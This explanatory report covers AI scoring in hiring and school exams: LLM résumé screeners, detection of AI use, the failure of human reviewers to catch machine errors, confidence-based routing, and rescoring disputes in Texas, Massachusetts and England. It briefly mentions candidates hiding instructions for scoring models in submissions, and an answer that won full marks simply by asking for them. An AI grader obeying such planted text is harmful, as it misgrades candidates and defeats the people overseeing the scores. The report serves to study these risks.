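An applicant's wording and layout can change the result even if nobody uses AI to write. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates and presented each one's qualifications in several ways, including with AI polish. Six small open models scored every version. Changing the presentation altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. Some pairs were equally qualified, so a small change could easily alter which candidate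 came first. The researchers compared types of change in only one model, where messy layout altered more outcomes than AI polish did.

Candidates can also try to hide instructions for the scoring model in a document, so employers need systems that treat everything a candidate submits as material to be scored and never as a command.

### Acting differently for an AI judge

Candidates may present themselves differently just because they think AI is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, most of them recruited online. People who believed AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they expected AI to value analysis.

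In one study, people rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected AI. In another, people ranked their own strengths for a chance to join a paid research pool. Many employers say that AI handles the first stages of their hiring and a human makes the final decision. Telling participants they would be assessed this way reduced the effect of expecting AI but did not remove it.

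The effect is small, and it would not change who gets hired if everyone exaggerated equally, but younger people changed their answers more than older people, which could distort comparisons between age groups. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer required a score above 6, a cut-off they chose as an illustration, 27% of participants would qualify only when AI assessed them. Some people would have crossed that cut-off by chance, because answers vary from one survey to the next. None of the studies checked whether the people who exaggerated would have been worse at a job.

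The effect disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider why their beliefs about the AI might be wrong. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* advises employers to say exactly what the AI evaluates. This would spare candidates from guessing, but it can make gaming easier. Telling candidates that an engine scores problem solving is fairly safe, but if they knew it counted long words, they would use more of them and the count would quickly become useless.

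### Can employers and examiners detect AI use?

Software that claims to recognise AI-written text or live AI help always makes some errors, and their effect depends on how many people cheat. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates cheat, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90 cheats and 18 honest candidates, 108 people in all, and misses ten cheats. One flagged person in six is innocent. The general formula is:

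share of flagged people who cheated = *cs* / [*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*]

Here *c* is the share of candidates who cheat, *s* is the share of cheaters the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest candidates it wrongly flags. If only ten of the 1,000 candidates cheat, the same detector flags nine cheaters and about 20 honest people, so more than two-thirds of those it flags are innocent. A seller could accurately advertise a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate in both cases.

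An average error rate can also hide unfairness. The 18 innocent people might be spread evenly among the honest candidates, or most might be second-language writers who use set phrases that the detector associates with AI. Examiners need to know the false-flag rate for each group, measured on work that people are known to have written alone.

A detector also can't show whether anyone broke a rule. A candidate who asked AI to correct the grammar in a letter they wrote might get the same result as one who asked it to write the whole letter. A flag is better used as a reason to collect more evidence. A 15-minute conversation with each of the 108 flagged candidates about their work would take 27 hours, which is a lot for a small employer but much less than interviewing all 1,000.

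A follow-up conversation tests whether candidates understand what they submitted. An interviewer might change one requirement and ask a programmer which parts of the code would need to change. Someone who used AI and understands the result could do well, so the conversation is better evidence of understanding than of authorship. The result also depends on the interviewer's judgement, which is inconsistent, and a nervous speaker may do badly. If the conversation is by video, the candidate could use AI again.

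Online proctoring, in which software or a person watches the candidate during a test, mainly stops simple cheating. Fabric tells employers to assume candidates can get around locked browsers and tab tracking, and to watch their behaviour instead. But a candidate who looks away from the screen may be thinking.

In-person rounds are harder to cheat in. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) recommends them, along with a clear explanation of which uses of AI are acceptable. In its survey, 62% of candidates said they would be more likely to apply for a job that required an in-person interview. They may not act on that preference, especially if they live far away or would have to take unpaid time off. Employers can limit this burden by inviting only finalists, but AI-assisted candidates may have displaced better ones in earlier rounds.

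A process record shows how a piece of work developed, for example through saved drafts or a log of edits. Galdin and Silbert's results suggest such records could be useful, since the time people spent on a proposal still predicted success after its wording no longer did. But the workers didn't know that anyone would judge them on how long they spent. If employers started to reward time spent, applicants could leave the page open without working on the proposal.

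### Which skill should the test measure?

All these defences assume that using AI is cheating, but whether it is depends on what the test is meant to measure. Built In reports that recruiters generally consider AI help in interviews inappropriate. Yet many of the same employers expect staff to use AI at work, so a test that bans it may measure a skill the job no longer requires.

The case for testing unaided skill is strongest in schools. A student who can't organise an argument alone will struggle to tell whether a chatbot has organised one well, and a diploma is supposed to describe what the student can do. Employers can similarly argue that everyone they hire will have the same AI tools, so they need to know what each person adds. But people who do well alone may not do best with AI. A programmer who writes excellent code but accepts every AI suggestion without checking it could be a poor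 hire.

Employers could settle much of this disagreement with data. They could give candidates one task with AI and one without, then see which score better predicts performance in a job where people use AI. If candidates rank nearly the same on both tasks, the choice hardly matters and the employer can use whichever is cheaper and more secure. If the rankings differ, the employer has to know how people will work on the job.

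A test of unaided skill must be taken where AI is unavailable, such as a supervised room, and its tasks must be short enough to finish there. Such a test leaves out revising, as New Jersey's one-session essay does, so examiners who drop coursework to prevent cheating also narrow the range of skills they assess.

A test that allows AI needs harder tasks. If one programmer solves four of ten problems alone and another solves eight, but both solve all ten with AI, the test no longer measures the difference between them. Better tasks might have unclear requirements, or include AI-written work with mistakes for the candidate to find. Every candidate should have the same model, because otherwise the score partly measures who has the best subscription. Examiners also have to recheck the difficulty and the cut score whenever the model changes, because the new model may be able to do tasks that used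 to need human judgement.

Some organisations already permit candidates to use AI. The International Baccalaureate, which runs an international school-leaving diploma, said in 2023 that students could quote AI-generated text in their work if they credited it. Crediting the quotations lets examiners judge the student's own writing separately. In 2025 the design-software company Canva began to expect candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI tools in technical interviews. These interviews measure what the candidate and the AI can do together, so a high score is much weaker evidence of what the candidate could do without AI.

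## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Exam boards and employers often answer doubts about machine scoring by promising that a person will check the scores. The check protects candidates only if that person notices and corrects wrong scores. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded that the vast majority of research found that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. It also warned that a formal human check can give officials a false sense of security about adopting them.

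### Four ways to combine people and machines

| Design | Errors it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every machine score | Any error the reviewer notices | Saves almost no work, and the visible score can sway the reviewer |
| A person and the machine score separately | Errors that make the two scores differ | A full set of human scores, plus time to settle disagreements |
| A person reads only selected responses | Errors in those responses | Nobody sees the other responses |
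| The machine checks human scores | Careless or unusual human marking | A full set of human scores, plus time spent on false alarms |

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. Suppose a reviewer would have given an essay 14 out of 20, but sees the machine's 10 and settles on 12. The records show a correction, but half the error remains. Williamson warns that scores can drift towards the machine's in this way when people review every mark.

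If the person and the machine score separately, the machine's mark can't influence the person's, but comparing the marks won't reveal an error they share, such as rewarding length. Someone also has to settle disagreements, and Williamson notes that this person must be confident weighing the likely faults of human and machine marks.

In England, senior examiners check samples of each examiner's paper-based marking, and the board can stop a poor marker and give their scripts to someone else, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*. A scoring engine may have marked the whole exam, so the equivalent remedy would be to re-mark every response. Re-marking only the affected responses is cheaper, but it would hold those students to slightly different criteria from everyone else.

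AI can also check human markers. In 2024 the exam board AQA planned to test this by comparing AI marks with those of senior markers, according to Tes' *Exams*. The approach has some promise, since the AI checker that Rogers and colleagues built for medical examiners found 77% of the examiners' factual errors. But language models are prone to anchoring too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave models an answer to score from 0 to 5, along with a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4, and found that earlier scores made the models' judgments less independent. An AI checker should therefore score the work before it receives the human marker's score.

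### Teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair mark. This was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the generous version, where only one was. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

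A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. In the harsh version, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points when it was labelled as AI's. That difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of 1.39. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%.

In the generous version, the average gap was 1.94 points with the colleague label and 1.82 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

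The larger problem may have little to do with AI. Teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error, and less of the generous one, even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake and the list showed them the right answers. Anchoring could explain this, but some teachers may have thought that 2 out of 10 was too discouraging. Every teacher saw a 5, so the experiment can't show what marks they would have given without it. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), a registered follow-up by the same researchers, includes a group that sees no suggested mark.

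It is also unclear why the AI label mattered. The researchers suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, and attribute most of the effect to a higher opinion of the AI marker's ability. Yet they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* stresses that younger and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The effect was significant in those groups but not among older or less confident teachers, though the researchers advise caution about the differences between groups.

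The 22% is a poor estimate of what would happen in a live exam, because the experiment tested a label on an invented case in one country and no student's result depended on it. Reviewers of a live system might have hundreds of scripts and no list of correct answers, which would make errors harder to spot, or they might take more care over a real student. The results still show that a qualified reviewer can leave much of an obvious error uncorrected.

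### Choosing job applicants with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, were about equally well qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either copied the preferences of real language models or reversed them.

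The researchers analysed 1,526 rounds. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
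| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted severely biased advice only a little. Even those who rated the advice as poor moved strongly towards its choices when it favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs.

The AI's picks were as well qualified as the people it passed over, though, so following its advice was not a mistake about any one candidate. The harm lies in the pattern across many decisions, which a reviewer who sees only a few applicants can hardly notice. Since the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, the experiment doesn't show whether people would follow it to a clearly worse choice. Participants did choose that candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 rounds, and the researchers excluded those 345, so a quick human review can miss a serious problem even when the AI hasn't recommended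 the wrong choice.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience seemed no better at resisting the bias. Evidence from real recruiters can be hard to interpret. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, decide for each job whether to consult the AI's recommendations, partly based on how difficult the job seems. Any difference between jobs filled with and without AI could therefore be due to the jobs rather than the AI.

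Overruling a machine does not always improve the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2018 study of 15 service companies in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires. An employer that counts how often its recruiters overrule the software learns little unless it also checks whether they were right.

### Why confident errors get through

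Many systems send people only the responses that the engine scores with low confidence. Developers typically choose the confidence threshold using responses that people have already scored, so that errors among the automatic scores stay below a limit.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiLLER*, built such a system for a university data-mining exam. A language model calculates a number, ℓ, for each possible mark, and a higher ℓ means a likelier mark. The system reports the likeliest mark and calculates its confidence as:

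confidence = e^(ℓ/T) for the likeliest mark / sum of e^(ℓ/T) for all possible marks

The developers choose T to make the confidence realistic, so that about 80% of marks with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Suppose ℓ is −4, −1, −2 and −3 for marks of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The system gives a mark of 1 at any T, but its confidence is 0.64 if T is 1 and 0.46 if T is 2. With a threshold of 0.50, the system would accept the mark if T is 1 and send the answer to a teacher if T is 2.

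In a test on 180 answers, the system sent 29 to the teacher, including 9 of the 12 that it had misgraded by two or more points. A random sample of 29 would have included about two. The other three large errors were among the 151 marks that the system accepted. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would have caught two of those three, but the teacher would have had to read 24 more answers.

In these figures, an error counts as caught once it reaches the teacher. But the teacher sees the predicted mark and might leave it unchanged, as many of the Greek teachers may have done. The system would also have left teachers with only 151 fewer answers to mark out of 976, because they had already marked 796 to train and adjust it. That share would be larger for a bigger class.

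Routing misses some errors because confidence measures how strongly the engine favours one mark over the others, and the engine can strongly favour a wrong mark. Before the model had enough training on the course, it gave full marks with maximum confidence to an answer that only asked for full marks. Raikote and colleagues also found that a value of T based on earlier years' exams made the model overconfident on the new exam.

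*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found widespread overconfidence in seven open-weight models that judged whether science answers met a requirement. About 86% of verdicts had confidence above 0.8, but only 70% to 78% were right, depending on the dataset, model size and method. When a right verdict was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher confidence typically only 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

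Asking the same model again did not solve the problem. When the researchers took five verdicts on each answer, all five agreed in 89.5% of cases. At least 21% of the majority verdicts were wrong, so at least about half of the wrong verdicts must have been unanimous. A rule that sent only split votes to a human reviewer would have missed these unanimous errors.

Stricter thresholds for accepting a machine's score catch more errors but leave more answers for people to mark. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) describes a calculus exam in Zurich for which cautious settings left about 70% of the items to human markers. An earlier system, *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote and colleagues, 2026), scored 35% to 65% of answers automatically while keeping agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, at 0.80 or higher.

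A random sample of the accepted scores can show how often confident errors occur, which is one reason to combine sampling with routing, as Texas does. But in a small exam where 3 of 151 accepted marks are badly wrong, a random sample of 15 will include none of them about 73% of the time. A large exam gives a better estimate, but most of the students with wrong marks still won't be in the sample.

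An exam board could also decide which marks to check by how much harm an error would do. In an earlier Zurich exam that AlGhamdi describes, about 95% of the students GPT-4 passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of those who deserved it. Having people mark every fail would catch the most harmful errors. The Greek experiment suggests that these people shouldn't see the AI's mark first, because teachers corrected the AI's marks less when they were harsh.

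### What might make review better

The best evidence is for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's score. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a medical study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. They deferred even more when they also saw the AI's explanation first. Medical diagnosis differs from marking, but in both it is easy to hide the AI's output until the reviewer has recorded their own judgment.

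People can also give a machine too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to AI than to a person with AI assistance. For exams, that favours sending each answer either to the machine or to a person who can't see the machine's mark, over asking people to approve machine marks.

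Scoring a sample independently can reveal a consistent bias with modest effort. AlGhamdi marked 20 exam papers from his own course without seeing Claude's marks, and found that Claude gave an average of 0.68 more marks out of 20 than he did. A reviewer who could see Claude's marks might have accepted such a small difference every time. Because AlGhamdi was the only human marker, the comparison can't show whether Claude was too generous or he was too strict.

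Evaluators at UT Southwestern can approve scores in bulk. Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons would make this harder, but a reviewer could copy the machine's explanation, and there seems to be little direct evidence that the requirement improves marking or hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* calls for experiments that compare people alone with people who see an AI prediction, with and without reasons tied to evidence. It also says reviewers need enough time, information and authority to correct the system.

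An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors, which means giving them some responses with scores it knows to be wrong and counting how many they correct. A reviewer who corrects 12 of 20 has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The planted errors have to resemble the engine's real ones, because obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. There is little direct evidence on whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful.

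*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts measuring whether oversight works with using a checklist to confirm that reviewers have had training or have a stop button. Many organisations may prefer the checklist because it is easier, but a reviewer could satisfy every item without ever correcting a score.

There is also little evidence that training reviewers helps. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. Taking the test appeared to increase selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The Greek study's researchers are developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI, but had reported no results by August 2026.

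## What happens when a candidate or school disputes a score?

Some wrong scores get past every internal check. After that, the person most likely to notice is the candidate, or a teacher or parent who knows the candidate's work. Whether they can get the score corrected depends on five things:

1. Notice: the candidate knows that software gave the score or influenced it.
2. Access: the candidate can see the response, the score and the reasons for it.
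3. An independent second judgement: a qualified person scores the response again without relying on the first score.
4. A workable deadline: the candidate has enough time to gather evidence and file the challenge.
5. A remedy that reaches the decision: the corrected score changes whatever depended on it, such as a failed test, a school's rating or a place on a shortlist.

A process that lacks one of these can fail even if the other four are excellent. For example, a careful human rescore is little help to a job applicant if the employer has already filled the job.

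### How Texas scores and rescores essays

Texas has released more figures on disputed scores than most places that use scoring engines. Its school tests are the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), students generally have to pass five of them, including two in English, to graduate from high school, and anyone who fails any STAAR test must get extra instruction.

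Texas students first answer each new question in a field test that doesn't count towards their scores. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that educators pick out responses that clearly illustrate each score, and human scorers study these before they score others. The scoring engine then learns to predict the human scores for that question. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it trains its engines on 3,000 human-scored essays. Before live scoring, the agency tests the engine on responses held back from training and requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. If an engine's scores later drift from human scores, the agency says it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected response.

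The engine scores every English-language response first. People then rescore at least a quarter of them, including unusual responses and those with uncertain scores. People score all the Spanish-language responses.

A parent or school district that disagrees with a score can ask for a person to rescore the response, but only the district's testing staff can file the request. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* requires the staff to supply a purchase order number and the district to pay $50 if the score doesn't improve. An agency official told the San Antonio Report that the fee is older than the scoring engine. A school official in the same article thought the fee was meant to stop districts from sending back every test.

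### What the rescoring figures show

*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the number of requests to rescore reading tests in three successive springs.

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | No figure | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | About 6,650 | 31% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | 21% |

The 2025 figure for raised scores is estimated from Menchaca's statement that the number doubled in 2026. The 2024 total may count something different from the districts' own records. Dallas alone sent more than 4,600 answers for review that year, according to the Longview News-Journal.

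A fifth of the disputed scores went up, while less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading responses changed, San Angelo LIVE! reported. Neither figure is an error rate, so neither shows how reliable the scoring was. The requests covered at most about 2% of the more than 3.2 million students who took the tests, and the figures don't show how many of the other scores would have risen if disputed.

The share of successful requests fell as the number of requests grew. Districts made about 42,900 more requests in 2026 than in 2025 and got about 6,650 more raised scores, so roughly 16% of the extra requests succeeded. Districts had probably sent their strongest cases first. Some also chose tests because a higher score would be valuable, not necessarily because the original score looked wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026),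 which summarises The Texas Tribune's reporting, mentions a district that submitted tests from students who were two points short of the next performance level.

In 2025 the agency did not let a review lower a score, the Longview News-Journal reported. The current fee rules refer only to whether a score improved, which is consistent with that policy but doesn't confirm it for 2026.

If scores can't fall, ordinary disagreement between scorers will raise some of them. Suppose two equally accurate scorers read the same 100 essays. They agree on 60, and the second gives a higher score on 20 and a lower score on the other 20. Under a rule that only allows increases, 20 of the 100 scores go up, almost exactly the 2026 rate, even though the second set of scores is no more accurate than the first.

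Appeals succeed more often when schools choose well which scores to dispute. Suppose that 1,000 essays all deserve a 6, and that any scorer has a 20% chance of giving such an essay a 5, a 60% chance of giving it a 6 and a 20% chance of giving it a 7. About 200 essays get a 5. If teachers recognise those 200 and send them back, a second scorer will give about 160 of them a 6 or a 7, so about 80% of the appeals will succeed. A high success rate can therefore mean that teachers are good at spotting unlucky scores. In the Estonian school-leaving exam, where people did all the marking, 60% of the students who appealed got a higher score.

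Noise of this kind can't easily explain the changes to Dallas's third-grade scores in 2025. The district sent in about 450 tests and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. Four-point jumps suggest that something specific went wrong with those essays. Mistaken automatic zeros are one possibility, since a human scorer who found real content in such an essay could add several points. The agency could test this by publishing how many of the raised scores had started at zero.

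### Was the computer or the human scorer more often wrong?

Computers had given 58% of the scores that rose in 2026, and people had given the other 42%. These percentages don't show which kind of score was more likely to rise, because that also depends on how many requests concerned each kind. The table shows how often each kind would have risen under three assumptions about the requests.

| Share of requests about computer scores | Computer scores that rose | Human scores that rose |
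|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 80% | 15% | 43% |

Human scorers gave 28% of the final scores on the state's 2024 tests. If requests in 2026 had involved the same mix of human and computer scores, a human score would have been nearly twice as likely to rise as a computer score. The engine sends people the borderline and unusual responses, on which any two scorers are more likely to disagree, so even that difference wouldn't show that people score less accurately.

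Several districts went to court over whether the state could publish its school ratings, arguing in part that automated scoring had made the test less valid. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed a lower court's decision and ruled for the state. Chief Justice Scott Brister reasoned, as quoted in the Longview News-Journal, that rescoring can show whether the engine's score matched a person's, but not necessarily which was right.

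That is true of any single essay, but over thousands of essays the direction of the disagreements would be good evidence, provided that the essays weren't picked for their low scores and that scores could fall as well as rise. If human readers gave higher scores than the engine to a random sample, the engine would be harsher than the readers it is supposed to imitate. Texas already has people read a random tenth of its essays without seeing the engine's score. If the state published how often those readers scored higher than the engine and how often lower, the public would learn more about the engine than it can from all 64,489 requests. For a fair comparison, the state would also need a second person to reread a random sample of the human-scored essays.

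Districts have drawn strong conclusions from their rescoring results anyway. Nearly 90% of the 250 or more districts that requested rescoring in 2026 had at least one score go up, according to Bot Mutiny. But if each request has a 21% chance of success, a district that sends in only ten tests has about a 91% chance of at least one increase. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of a small West Texas district, makes a better point in the Longview News-Journal. The state told her that writing scores naturally vary, yet it uses them in school ratings that make no allowance for that variation.

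### Does the Texas process work for students?

The Texas agency announced the engine publicly by posting a description of the process in December 2023, when computer scoring began. Three months later, in *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024), it told testing coordinators about further material. An individual student may still not know whether a computer or a person scored their essay, because the agency's description of the student reports lists only points, a scale score and a performance level. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that requests rose because superintendents talked to one another and saw media coverage. If she is right, many districts could have challenged scores earlier but didn't realise it was worthwhile.

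Access to scored essays in Texas has improved. After the first computer-scored tests in December 2023, districts could make an appointment to see only essays that had received a zero, and the Texas Education Agency wouldn't discuss the scoring at these viewings because it wanted to reuse the questions. For spring tests, parents can now see the questions and their child's answers online. They can compare an essay with the published rubric and sample responses, but the agency's list of what parents can see doesn't include the reasons for an essay's score.

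A person, not the engine, does all the rescoring. In its published description, the agency doesn't say whether this person can see the original score, which matters because reviewers tend to give scores close to one they have already seen. The agency runs both the test and the review, so no outside body reviews the score.

The deadlines give districts more time than they give families. For the December 2025 tests, districts got their data on January 15, 2026 and could request rescoring until January 29, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). Results were due in the family portal on January 28. A parent who first saw a score there had about a day to read the essay, decide the score was wrong and persuade the district to request rescoring.

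The fee also puts families at a disadvantage. At the 2026 success rate, a district pays about $190 in fees for every score it gets raised. A large district can justify that expense as a way to improve its ratings. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, told The Dallas Morning News that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion. Students therefore depend on their district's willingness to pay. Two students who wrote equally good essays and got the same wrong score can end up with different results because only one student's district asked for a review.

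A successful challenge can change a student's classes or a school's rating. In 2025, Dallas submitted tests from 59 Thomas Jefferson students for rescoring, and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven students went from failing their English test to passing it, which spared some of them a remedial class and let one stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. In 2026, Dallas officials estimated that requested and automatic rescores together had helped five schools get a better state rating, including one that got a C instead of a D.

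Arlington, another large district, filed a valid challenge on time, but it did not affect the state's initial ratings. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025) reports that the district submitted 4,370 requests. In late July the agency told the district that a problem on the agency's side would keep the new scores out of that summer's ratings. The state published the ratings in August, and district officials said five schools had received lower grades than they deserved. Parents comparing schools saw the old grades for about four months. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 Arlington schools got higher scores in December 2025, in some cases enough to turn an F into a D.

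### Automatic rescoring near a performance level

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically sent an essay for human rescoring, at no charge, if the student's total is one point short of the next performance level. House Bill 8 makes this a legal requirement and has the state pay for any requested rescore that raises a score. The law takes effect for testing in 2027–28, when a new test replaces STAAR, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Districts and charter schools will keep the right to request a rescore, but the law doesn't give parents that right.

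Automatic rescoring helps students whose parents never look at the portal and whose districts won't pay for a rescore. It also focuses rescoring on cases where a small error would change the result. But it misses the largest errors. A student who wrongly lost five points on an essay may be five points below the next level, and nobody will reread the essay unless the district asks.

It also makes the test slightly easier to pass, because students one point below the passing score get a second chance, while those who barely passed by luck keep their pass. If a second scorer would raise a fifth of the scores just below the line by chance alone, a fifth of those students will pass. A state may well prefer that to failing students who deserved to pass, but it should account for the effect when comparing pass rates before and after the change.

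Each year, without waiting for complaints, content experts in Texas look for short typed answers, such as a single word or number, that the scoring rules rejected but that deserve credit. They might accept "ferst" for "first", for example. In 2026 about 27,200 students gained credit this way, The Texas Tribune reported, and the state updated the affected school ratings without an appeal. The engine hadn't scored any of these answers. Essays have no list of acceptable answers, so the same method wouldn't work directly for them, but the state could search for every essay that the engine gave a zero for the same reason and have people reread them.

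### The Massachusetts error of 2025

In Massachusetts, one teacher's doubts about three essays led to corrections across the state. Each summer, the state releases preliminary results from its school tests, the MCAS, to districts so that they can report problems. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed that some scores didn't match the essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread the three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

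The state reported the errors to its testing contractor, Cognia, which traced them to a temporary technical fault and had the affected essays rescored. The state says it resolved the problem in early August, before families received their full reports. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts, had wrong scores. The state described this as one or two students per district on average, but the figures work out to nearly ten essays per district.

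An error rate of 0.2% is low, and human scorers would probably make more mistakes. How the state found the errors is more worrying. People also score 10% of MCAS essays to check the engine. If those essays were a random sample, they should have included about 140 with faulty scores. Among 75,000 checked essays, 140 errors would barely change the average agreement between the engine and human scorers, so a state that watched only the average could miss them. A list of the largest disagreements, such as a zero from the engine and a six from a person, would have made the fault much easier to see.

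The teacher succeeded because he or she could compare the essays with their scores while the scores were still preliminary, and because the district and the state both acted on the report. Students in the other 144 districts also got corrected scores, even if nobody at their schools had noticed a problem. Texas's process, by contrast, mainly corrects the tests that districts send in, although the agency says it would rescore all affected responses if it found an engine at fault.

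### Academic judgement in England and Wales

University students in England and Wales who have used up their university's own appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering matters of academic judgement. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement for which an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student can complain that the university lost a page, ignored its own rules or got the facts wrong, but can't ask the OIA to decide that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58.

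The rule is sensible because adjudicators aren't experts in every subject and would be poor at re-marking a chemistry dissertation. But it assumes that an expert has read the work and formed a view. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), by Jim Dickinson, argues that a machine's mark may therefore fall outside the rule. The OIA can examine questions of fact, including who or what decided the mark.

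Universities usually say that an academic will check and approve each mark. Dickinson doubts that this is enough, because a marker who sees the AI's mark first may never form their own view. If an academic approves marks quickly enough to save the university time, it is hard to argue that they have judged the work.

However, even if software produced the 58, deciding whether the essay deserves a 65 still takes an academic expert, so the OIA would have good reason not to choose the mark itself. It could more plausibly find the process unfair and tell the university to have an academic mark the essay. The university might also argue that its staff exercised academic judgement when they wrote the rubric and tested the engine on their own students' work. But that would be a judgement about the engine's general quality, and the student's complaint is about one essay.

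A case summary that the OIA published in July 2025 shows that a student who only suspects machine marking will struggle to prove it. An MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA accepted that the marker's own description of the process deserved more weight than an AI detector's result. The case didn't test Dickinson's argument, because the university never said that AI had been involved. A university that kept a record of what the software produced and what the academic changed could settle such a dispute quickly.

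### Rejected job applicants

Job applicants are usually worse off than students at every step. Students normally get a score, but applicants seldom see one. Most get a short rejection, which could reflect an AI interview score, a recruiter's opinion or the fact that the employer had already filled the job. It isn't clear how often applicants ask for reasons or a review, or what they get when they do. Their legal rights to either depend on where they live.

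Even notices seem rare. Only 13 of the 391 employers that researchers checked in New York City had posted one, though some may not have had to. The city received just two complaints in two years, but a low number of complaints can be misleading. In Texas, requests rose more than twentyfold in two years while the basic scoring method stayed the same.

Suppose 200 people record an interview and the employer invites the 20 highest scorers, who all got at least 71, to a second interview. One applicant gets a 64 because speech recognition garbled an answer, and would have got a 73 with a correct transcript. To correct the score, the applicant has to learn that software scored the interview, obtain the transcript, find the mistake and get someone to score the answer again. The employer then has to interview a 21st person or withdraw someone else's invitation. If it has already hired somebody, the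 most it can easily offer is an interview for the next vacancy.

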